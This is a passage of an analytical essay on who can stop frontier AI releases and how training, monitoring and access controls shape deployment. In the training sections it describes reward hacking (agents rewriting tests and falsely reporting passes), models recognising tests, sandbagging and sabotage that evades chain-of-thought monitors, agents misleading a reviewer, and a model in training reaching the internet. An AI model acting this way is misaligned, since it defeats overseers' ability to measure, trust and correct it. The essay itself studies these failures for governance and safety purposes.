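The agreement also preserved the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the Foundation's directors. The committee, whose members do not report to the chief executive, can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the limits of OpenAI's framework.

The committee's independence is less clear. When the restructuring took effect, its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sat on the Foundation's board but could only observe meetings of the company's board. The Foundation's other directors, including Altman, sat on both. If Kolter had clashed with the company, he would have needed support from colleagues who were also responsible for running it.

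OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews models before the question of release reaches the committee, but it can only make recommendations. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and the board can reverse it. The group's members are employees, so the leaders they advise also control their jobs. If those leaders reject the group's advice, the committee can overrule them, but only if it learns of the disagreement in time.

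The attorneys general could also agree to relax the commitments OpenAI made to them in the 2025 agreement, which is a weakness of the arrangement. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) speculated about this, saying he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to list on the stock market at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's legal duty

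Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company the next year. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called this a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

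Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit, but this duty seems to give people outside the board little power to stop a release. The law leaves the balancing almost entirely to the directors, who meet their duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance. Shareholders of a listed company can if together they hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, but a shareholder who sues may well want more profit rather than more caution.

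The duty therefore permits restraint without requiring much of it. Investors will struggle to show that Anthropic's board acted unlawfully, whether it withholds a profitable model or weighs the danger and releases it anyway. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value.

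### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's more distinctive safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold special Class T stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, is one of the newest trustees.

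The Trust cannot veto a model's release. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can give advice and change who sits on the board. The board can then dismiss the chief executive or order him to delay the release.

Critics have long doubted whether even that power was secure. The Trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They described this as a failsafe to protect stockholders, and said the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic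 had never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the voting thresholds in the company's charter and counted the absence of anything worse slightly in Anthropic's favour.

By autumn 2026 the rules had changed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the certificate Anthropic amended that September and found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Any way to dissolve the Trust would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

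Meanwhile, a vacant board seat had weakened the Trust. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who checked whether the company had kept its promise of a majority, answered "Kinda". One of the four Trust-appointed directors resigned in May, and the trustees had still not filled his seat on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. As loops notes, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. He and the two other shareholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the Trust's directors for several months.

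### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The prospectus it filed on 26 October sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
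| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for directors the Trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of directors for a majority of authorised seats |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a limited set of matters |
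| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | No general vote |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before the founders' block. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their single share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more stock to the public does not dilute the share's voting power. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI.

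The listing protected the company from outside investors, but it did not give the Trust final authority. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In June, Fortune had reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. On Mowshowitz's reading, that power now lies mainly with insiders. They may care more about the mission than a pension fund does, but unlike the trustees, they are not disinterested. The Class F share carries no right to profits, but each of the seven founders held more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September.

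Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

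### The Race to the Top

The founders' votes matter because the founders share a theory about why Anthropic should build frontier models at all. Dario Amodei calls it the "Race to the Top". In his latest statement of it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His argument can be laid out in six premises, the last of which he leaves mostly implicit:

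1. The risks of AI depend on how people build and govern it. They are not a fixed probability of disaster.
2. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so it matters how each of them does so.
3. A careful developer can find safety methods and practices that other companies can adopt.
4. Competition for talent, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to adopt them.
5. A leading company has more influence on the others than one that trails.
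6. The risk that Anthropic removes in this way is greater than the risk it adds by speeding up the field.

Amodei's main evidence for the fourth premise comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one executive's account of his rivals' behavior. The spread of safety frameworks fits the theory better, since OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic did. But governments were also pressing for such policies at the time, and companies can copy a weaker promise as easily as a stronger one.

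Amodei concedes "a real tension" between the last two premises, because being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up. He believes the company's record vindicates the strategy, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. By competing to build superintelligence, it spurs others to do the same, and he considers the safety standard it offers in return "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei undercuts his own case for leading by saying in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Only the extra influence of first place over second can therefore justify taking the lead, and it has to outweigh all the acceleration that comes from being first.

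This seems to me the strongest point against the theory, but it doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has measured either quantity. Leading adds little danger if rivals would move just as fast without Anthropic ahead of them, but it may add a lot if they match every advance within weeks.

The theory also affects how its believers will judge a proposal to stop. If a company's lead makes the whole industry safer, losing it harms safety as well as revenue, so a founder could sincerely vote to release a worrying model on safety grounds. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time, or to act if he did.

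### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained an ethics board, but Google never published its membership. Talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure ended in 2021 without producing one. Google DeepMind is now part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Earlier versions of its safety framework named internal councils that would review the response when a model neared a dangerous capability level. Above those councils are DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's board can remove Pichai, and the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold enough votes to replace the board.

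At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of these powers. He is chairman and chief executive, and his special shares carry a majority of the votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares Anthropic's founder shares to his, but seven people must agree at Anthropic, whereas Zuckerberg can decide alone. Meta's other shareholders have little power to force a change. For years activists raised children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but the pressure that led to this came from outside the company's governance.

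xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive, and SpaceX's own listing in 2026 concentrated power in his hands. Someone at xAI may be able to object to a release, but Musk can overrule them and no shareholder can realistically remove him.

A person who controls a company can decide to withhold, slow or limit a release faster than a committee can, if that person wants to. Outsiders don't know whether safety reviewers at these three companies can appeal past an executive who disagrees with them. They also don't know who can delay a launch while an objection is pending, whether objections reach the directors, or how often executives have gone ahead despite objections.

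### Employees as an informal check

Frontier developers depend on a few thousand people with rare skills, who can refuse to work. Employees showed this power most clearly in November 2023, but they used it to restore a chief executive rather than to restrain one. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt.

Since then employees have more often pressed for caution. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. That month the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. California's SB-53 now protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report serious dangers to the authorities.

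An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay with almost the same title that September. The timing suggests that the letter's language had reached the leadership of at least one company, though it doesn't show that the letter changed his mind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of its market debut, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months.

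The broadest sign of dissent is an Axios report, published after Anthropic's stock-market debut and based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the debate had come to include whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. Some insiders thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted training halted. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher's fear that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

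The two dozen unnamed people are a small fraction of the workforce (Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September), and people who talk to reporters are not a random sample. But they are in a position to know things the public does not. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today connects that reply to Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model.

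Resignation is a weak tool for stopping a particular release. The person who leaves loses access to the facts and any say in the next decision, and the colleagues who remain may be less worried. Resigning can also backfire. A group of worried people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which became another company at the frontier.

### If the safety team says no and the chief executive says yes

A developer might finish a model and find that its safety team opposes releasing it, its chief executive supports releasing it, and a rival will launch a similar model the next morning.

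In a hypothetical dispute at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends against a release and the chief executive rejects the recommendation, as the framework allows. He cannot yet cite the framework's clause about rivals, because the rival hasn't released anything, but he doesn't need it if he judges the existing safeguards sufficient. The launch goes ahead unless the Safety and Security Committee intervenes. If the committee hears of the dispute and votes that night to halt the release, its decision formally prevails, and the company's directors are not allowed to cite lost customers as a reason to resist. The chief executive could appeal to the rest of the Foundation's board, most of whom also oversee the company. He could also count on employees to remember that most of them threatened to quit when the board fired him in 2023, and that he was reinstated.

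At Anthropic, a safety team's objection to a release first goes to executives. Under versions of its policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together had the final say on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who now has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. If both judge the safeguards adequate, the objection fails unless the board steps in. A majority of directors could order a delay, and the Trust's directors have that majority when every seat is filled. Under the certificate in force in early October, with one seat vacant, they could have tied three to three and lost to the chief executive's casting vote.

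The trustees cannot order anything that night. Over the following weeks, they could replace their directors with people willing to dismiss the chief executive. The founders' 50.1% would not prevent this, because it does not elect those directors. To protect him, at least four founders would have to agree and then win enough employee votes to overrule the Trust.

The chief executive could probably go ahead with the launch at both companies. OpenAI has a body that can forbid it, whereas Anthropic's trustees can punish it later, which may deter a chief executive who expects to need the board's support. In both cases, objectors have to find out, convene and vote before morning, while the chief executive only has to let the launch proceed as scheduled. If each release required the written consent of an independent committee, the chief executive would have to obtain it before the deadline.

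## How training methods affect the decision to deploy

Training can teach a model the behavior that makes it suitable for customers, or introduce faults that lead the developer to withhold it. It can also make tests less informative, so that the developer can't tell which has happened. When testers find a fault, the developer often tries to fix it with more training.

### Training from written principles

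Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, and train the models on it. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and released a much longer version in January 2026. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it since. Both companies rank the parties a model takes instructions from. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. Anthropic uses a similar order but relies more on explaining its reasons and on the model's judgement.

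Under the Model Spec, an agent doing open-ended, high-stakes work needs an agreed "scope of autonomy". This covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects people will accept, when it must check back and when it must stop. The agent should not take up goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting passwords and computing power. Anthropic gives more weight to the delays that interruptions cause. On long tasks, it wants its Claude models to find ways to ask a person a question while continuing to work, or to make reversible choices. It wants them to take the most care just before a destructive step, when waiting for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

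Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part, but it should not resist retraining or shutdown by lying, sabotaging work or trying to escape. Anthropic asks this because training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without anyone noticing, including the model itself. A mistaken release is easier to undo if the model accepts correction.

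Written principles matter only once they affect a model's weights. Anthropic has Claude models write training material based on its constitution, including conversations in which a principle matters, suitable answers, and rankings of better and worse answers. OpenAI uses a two-stage method called deliberative alignment. In the first stage, engineers show the safety rules to a reasoning model that has so far been trained only to be helpful. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, referring to the rules, in what developers call a chain of thought, and then answers the request. The engineers delete the rules from the record and fine-tune a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, another model that can read the rules scores the trained model's answers.

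A developer has to observe a model in situations that training did not cover to find out whether the training worked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found it better at staying within its authorised scope, the actions and systems an agent has permission to use. The company now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment test before wider use by employees.

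Such tests catch only the failures their designers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that no existing pre-deployment test had covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to do better on them. It found that this also led to safer behaviour in real use. Limited internal use provided evidence that the tests had not, but it also exposed OpenAI's own systems to the failures.

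### How rewards for finished tasks can teach a fault

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, usually scoring them on the result. Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program without touching the files that contain the automatic tests. The grading software runs the tests and gives one point if they all pass and none if they don't. An honest repair earns the point in 40% of attempts, while rewriting the tests earns it in 95%. At first, the agent tries rewriting the tests only 5% of the time.

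In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the share of attempts that use a method by the average score the method earned, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. After one round, the shortcut's share is:

0.05 × 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 0.11

The share reaches 23% after two rounds, 63% after four and 90% after six. The instruction about the test files had no effect on the score, so training could reward disobedience without anyone intending it, even if the agent had no prior wish to disobey.

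The same process can teach an agent to misreport its work. If the grader reads the agent's closing summary instead of running the tests, the agent gets a point for falsely reporting that all ten tests pass and nothing for honestly reporting that two still fail.

A developer could add a check for edited tests. If a caught edit scores zero, the check must catch more than about 58% of edits for honest work to score higher on average, because 0.95 × (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40. If each caught edit loses a point instead, the check must catch more than about 28%. But an imperfect check can train the agent to prefer edits that are harder to detect, because the only edits that earn points are the ones the check misses.

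Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also happens outside toy examples. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. According to Business Today's summary of the Axios report on dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic, more capable models can also become better at manipulating rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. That account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but the pattern is to be expected, since a more capable agent finds more shortcuts. Overstepping is also the kind of fault that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

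### Models that recognise a test

A developer can train a fault out of a model only if it can measure the fault. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used a version of deliberative alignment with rules against deceiving people. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

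The researchers also read the models' reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The rate of such signs rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The researchers then altered the reasoning to see whether this awareness affected behaviour. The model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning included the idea that it was being tested, and more when they removed that idea. A good test result may therefore be at least partly due to the model recognising the test.

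A test can still be useful if a model recognises 20.6% of tests. Suppose the model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. Testers will measure a rate of 9.8% if it recognises 2% of tests, 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%, and only 1%, a tenth of the real rate, if it recognises 90%. The figures from the 2025 study include only awareness that appeared in the written reasoning, and a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it.

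### Reasoning that people can read

Monitorability is how well people or other software can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. For example, OpenAI says a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing so. According to Gizmodo, the company says that reading these chains has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Gizmodo also mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that described the method as valuable but "fragile".

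GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on "a substantial decrease". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

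These results make Astra's apparent improvement in alignment harder to interpret. OpenAI's monitors examine tool actions and any available reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a similar monitor produced the flags in the Codex simulation, Astra could have received half as many because it misbehaved half as often, or because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. For example, if each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases in Sol and 40 in Astra, it would produce the reported ratio without any improvement in behaviour. This is probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI's other tests also found that Astra violates security restrictions less often. But a developer can no longer assume that fewer flags mean less misbehaviour when the model's reasoning is also becoming harder to read.

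Part of the concern is that OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work without writing it down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

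Training can also make a model harder to monitor if the grader penalizes what the model writes in its chain of thought. If a grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn. In an OpenAI experiment published in 2025, a model penalized for such thoughts kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention. OpenAI therefore tries to show automated graders only the model's actions and answer, not its reasoning. Monitors may still read the reasoning, as long as their findings don't affect the score.

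OpenAI has broken this rule by accident. In 2026 it disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The incident suggests that a small amount of accidental grading does little visible harm, and that a developer can break its own rule without knowing.

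OpenAI has since proposed limiting development based partly on monitorability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a plan by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for industry-wide capability limits. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The plan leaves open who would enforce the limits.

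### Using AI to repair a model

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to have the faults that now need study. He argues that developers could now greatly reduce the risk by spending even an extra year or two on alignment. His argument assumes that developers can fix these faults, and can do so fast enough to keep up with models' new abilities.

In August 2026 Anthropic published evidence that AI can do some of the work of fixing alignment failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already introduced an agent that reduced individual safety failures, such as flattering users or showing political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested automated researchers on ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks.

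For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short description of a training method and submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again.

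The score measured how much of the possible improvement on a test the training had achieved. A model that went from 50% to 80% would score 60%, because it gained 30 of a possible 50 points. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. If the model failed to improve on any one test, the combined score was therefore zero, so an agent could not win by excelling only at the easy tests.

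The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also mostly worked when tested with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations and talks to the model over several turns. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

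The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Twenty-eight researchers, all with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop them, but could not see how an idea scored and then revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas people supplied about four ideas per failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check for damage to the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. That is useful when an agent costs about $4 an hour, against the $150 they paid a researcher.

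The check on other abilities could also reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for deception. Each model's drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. A repair that makes a model more honest but worse at following instructions could be a bad trade-off for an agent that has to stay within its permissions.

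A monitor found cheating in 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would need before a release. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's alignment score in Petri to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

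### Whether repair removes a fault or hides it

A model may score better after further training because it has lost the fault, or because it has learned to hide it during tests. Chen and colleagues' results on unseen tests are evidence against the simplest kind of hiding, in which a model memorises the right answers to particular questions. They also found that training against a single test did not fix the fault on others, so they used several. Models this small probably recognise few tests anyway.

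The results are weaker evidence about a frontier model that can recognise a simulation. Petri's situations vary, but they are all artificial, so a model that behaves well whenever something looks artificial could pass. For the larger models, including Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if they can measure the awareness.

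A developer can look for hidden faults by building tests from real incidents, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and then checking whether behaviour in real use improves as much as the scores. It can also study the model's internal activity rather than its words, or trace the fault to the reward that produced it. If the developer in the earlier example trains the agent back down to a 5% rate of editing tests but keeps the same grader, six more rounds will bring the rate back to 90%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters to a developer that keeps training a model after repairing it.

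They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. But some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and no test exists for faults nobody has seen yet. I would therefore treat a successful repair as a reason to allow closely monitored use inside the company, and ask for evidence from that use before a general release.

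### A safety case before training begins

A safety case usually supports a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making this argument earlier, before frontier reinforcement learning continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse with the rigour applied to aircraft or nuclear plants.

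*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) and *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, in Chinese) describe what OpenAI thinks the documentation should cover.

| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Rewards | Check training tasks for exploitable flaws, using agents and people, and penalise models that exploit them |
| Evidence | Track how often models recognise tests, set levels that block progress, and hide the reasoning from graders |
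| Containment | Attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach, using versions of the model from the run itself |
| Monitoring | Watch actions live, store records that nobody can alter, and pause the run automatically if staff do not answer an urgent alert in time |
| Authority | Let several senior managers each veto the run, and count safety in the performance reviews of those who lead it |
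| Consequences | Trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models |

The last requirement matters because one model's faults can spread to another. If a misaligned model grades its successor during training, removing the first model does not undo the effect of its scores on the second.

OpenAI limits the proposal to reinforcement learning and excludes internal and external deployment. Training and deployment are hard to separate when a model trains with live tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, counts applying a system to certain real-world tasks as deployment, even without a release. A training exercise may have an invented goal, but if the agent has a working internet connection, its actions reach real computers while its weights are still changing. In September 2026 a model in training used a network fault to gain limited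 internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, although nobody had decided to deploy it.

A training run with live internet access can be riskier than a release, because the developer has not finished testing the model's alignment. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and now believes that frontier models should train without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. The drawback is that a model first uses the open internet after training, and may behave differently there from how it behaved on the copies used in training.

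A company also has to argue that a training run is safe before the model is finished. A model may acquire new abilities and faults during the run, so an argument that was sound at the start may no longer hold. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It has also invited an outside group, METR, to assess alignment and monitoring in its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, another outside group, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

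## Restricting access to prevent misuse

Misuse is harm that people cause by getting a model to do what they ask. An agent that follows every instruction and never exceeds its permissions can still do great harm, because it works as well for a thief as for a security engineer. Making the model more obedient doesn't reduce misuse, so a developer worried about it has to control who can use the model or what they can ask it to do.

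Preventing misuse is hard in areas such as computer security, where the same request can be legitimate or malicious. A bank's engineers might ask a model to find a flaw in their server software and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to confirm that the flaw matters. A criminal who wants to rob the bank would send the same request. The developer can't tell who is asking from the request alone, so it needs to know something about the sender.

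### The means of restriction

The simplest method is a list of approved users. The developer picks organisations it trusts, agrees with each one on how it will use the model, and cuts off any that break the agreement. Identity checks let the developer add applicants it doesn't already know. These checks can establish who an applicant is and where they work, but not what they will do with the model. Anyone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions.

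Classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, let the developer block misuse while serving everyone else, but they miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it will block 95 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Loosening the classifier annoys fewer customers but lets more attacks through. Attackers can also keep trying. If each disguised request has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed, unless the developer notices and closes the account first.

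A developer can combine these methods by offering two versions of the same model. The public version has strict classifiers, and approved users get a version without them. Security firms can then work without being constantly blocked, and the developer has less reason to loosen the classifiers for everyone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is strikingly capable at computer security. When a user told it to, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published few details because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found still had no fix. This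 was the responsible choice, but it meant that outsiders had to take most of the findings on trust.

Earlier models could also find software flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview’s ability to exploit them. The model could turn a flaw into an exploit primitive, a building block that gives an attacker a small unauthorized power, such as reading protected memory. It could then combine several primitives into a complete attack. Attackers have usually needed scarce experts for this work, and Help Net Security’s *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* notes that the difficulty of turning a bug into a working exploit has always slowed them down.

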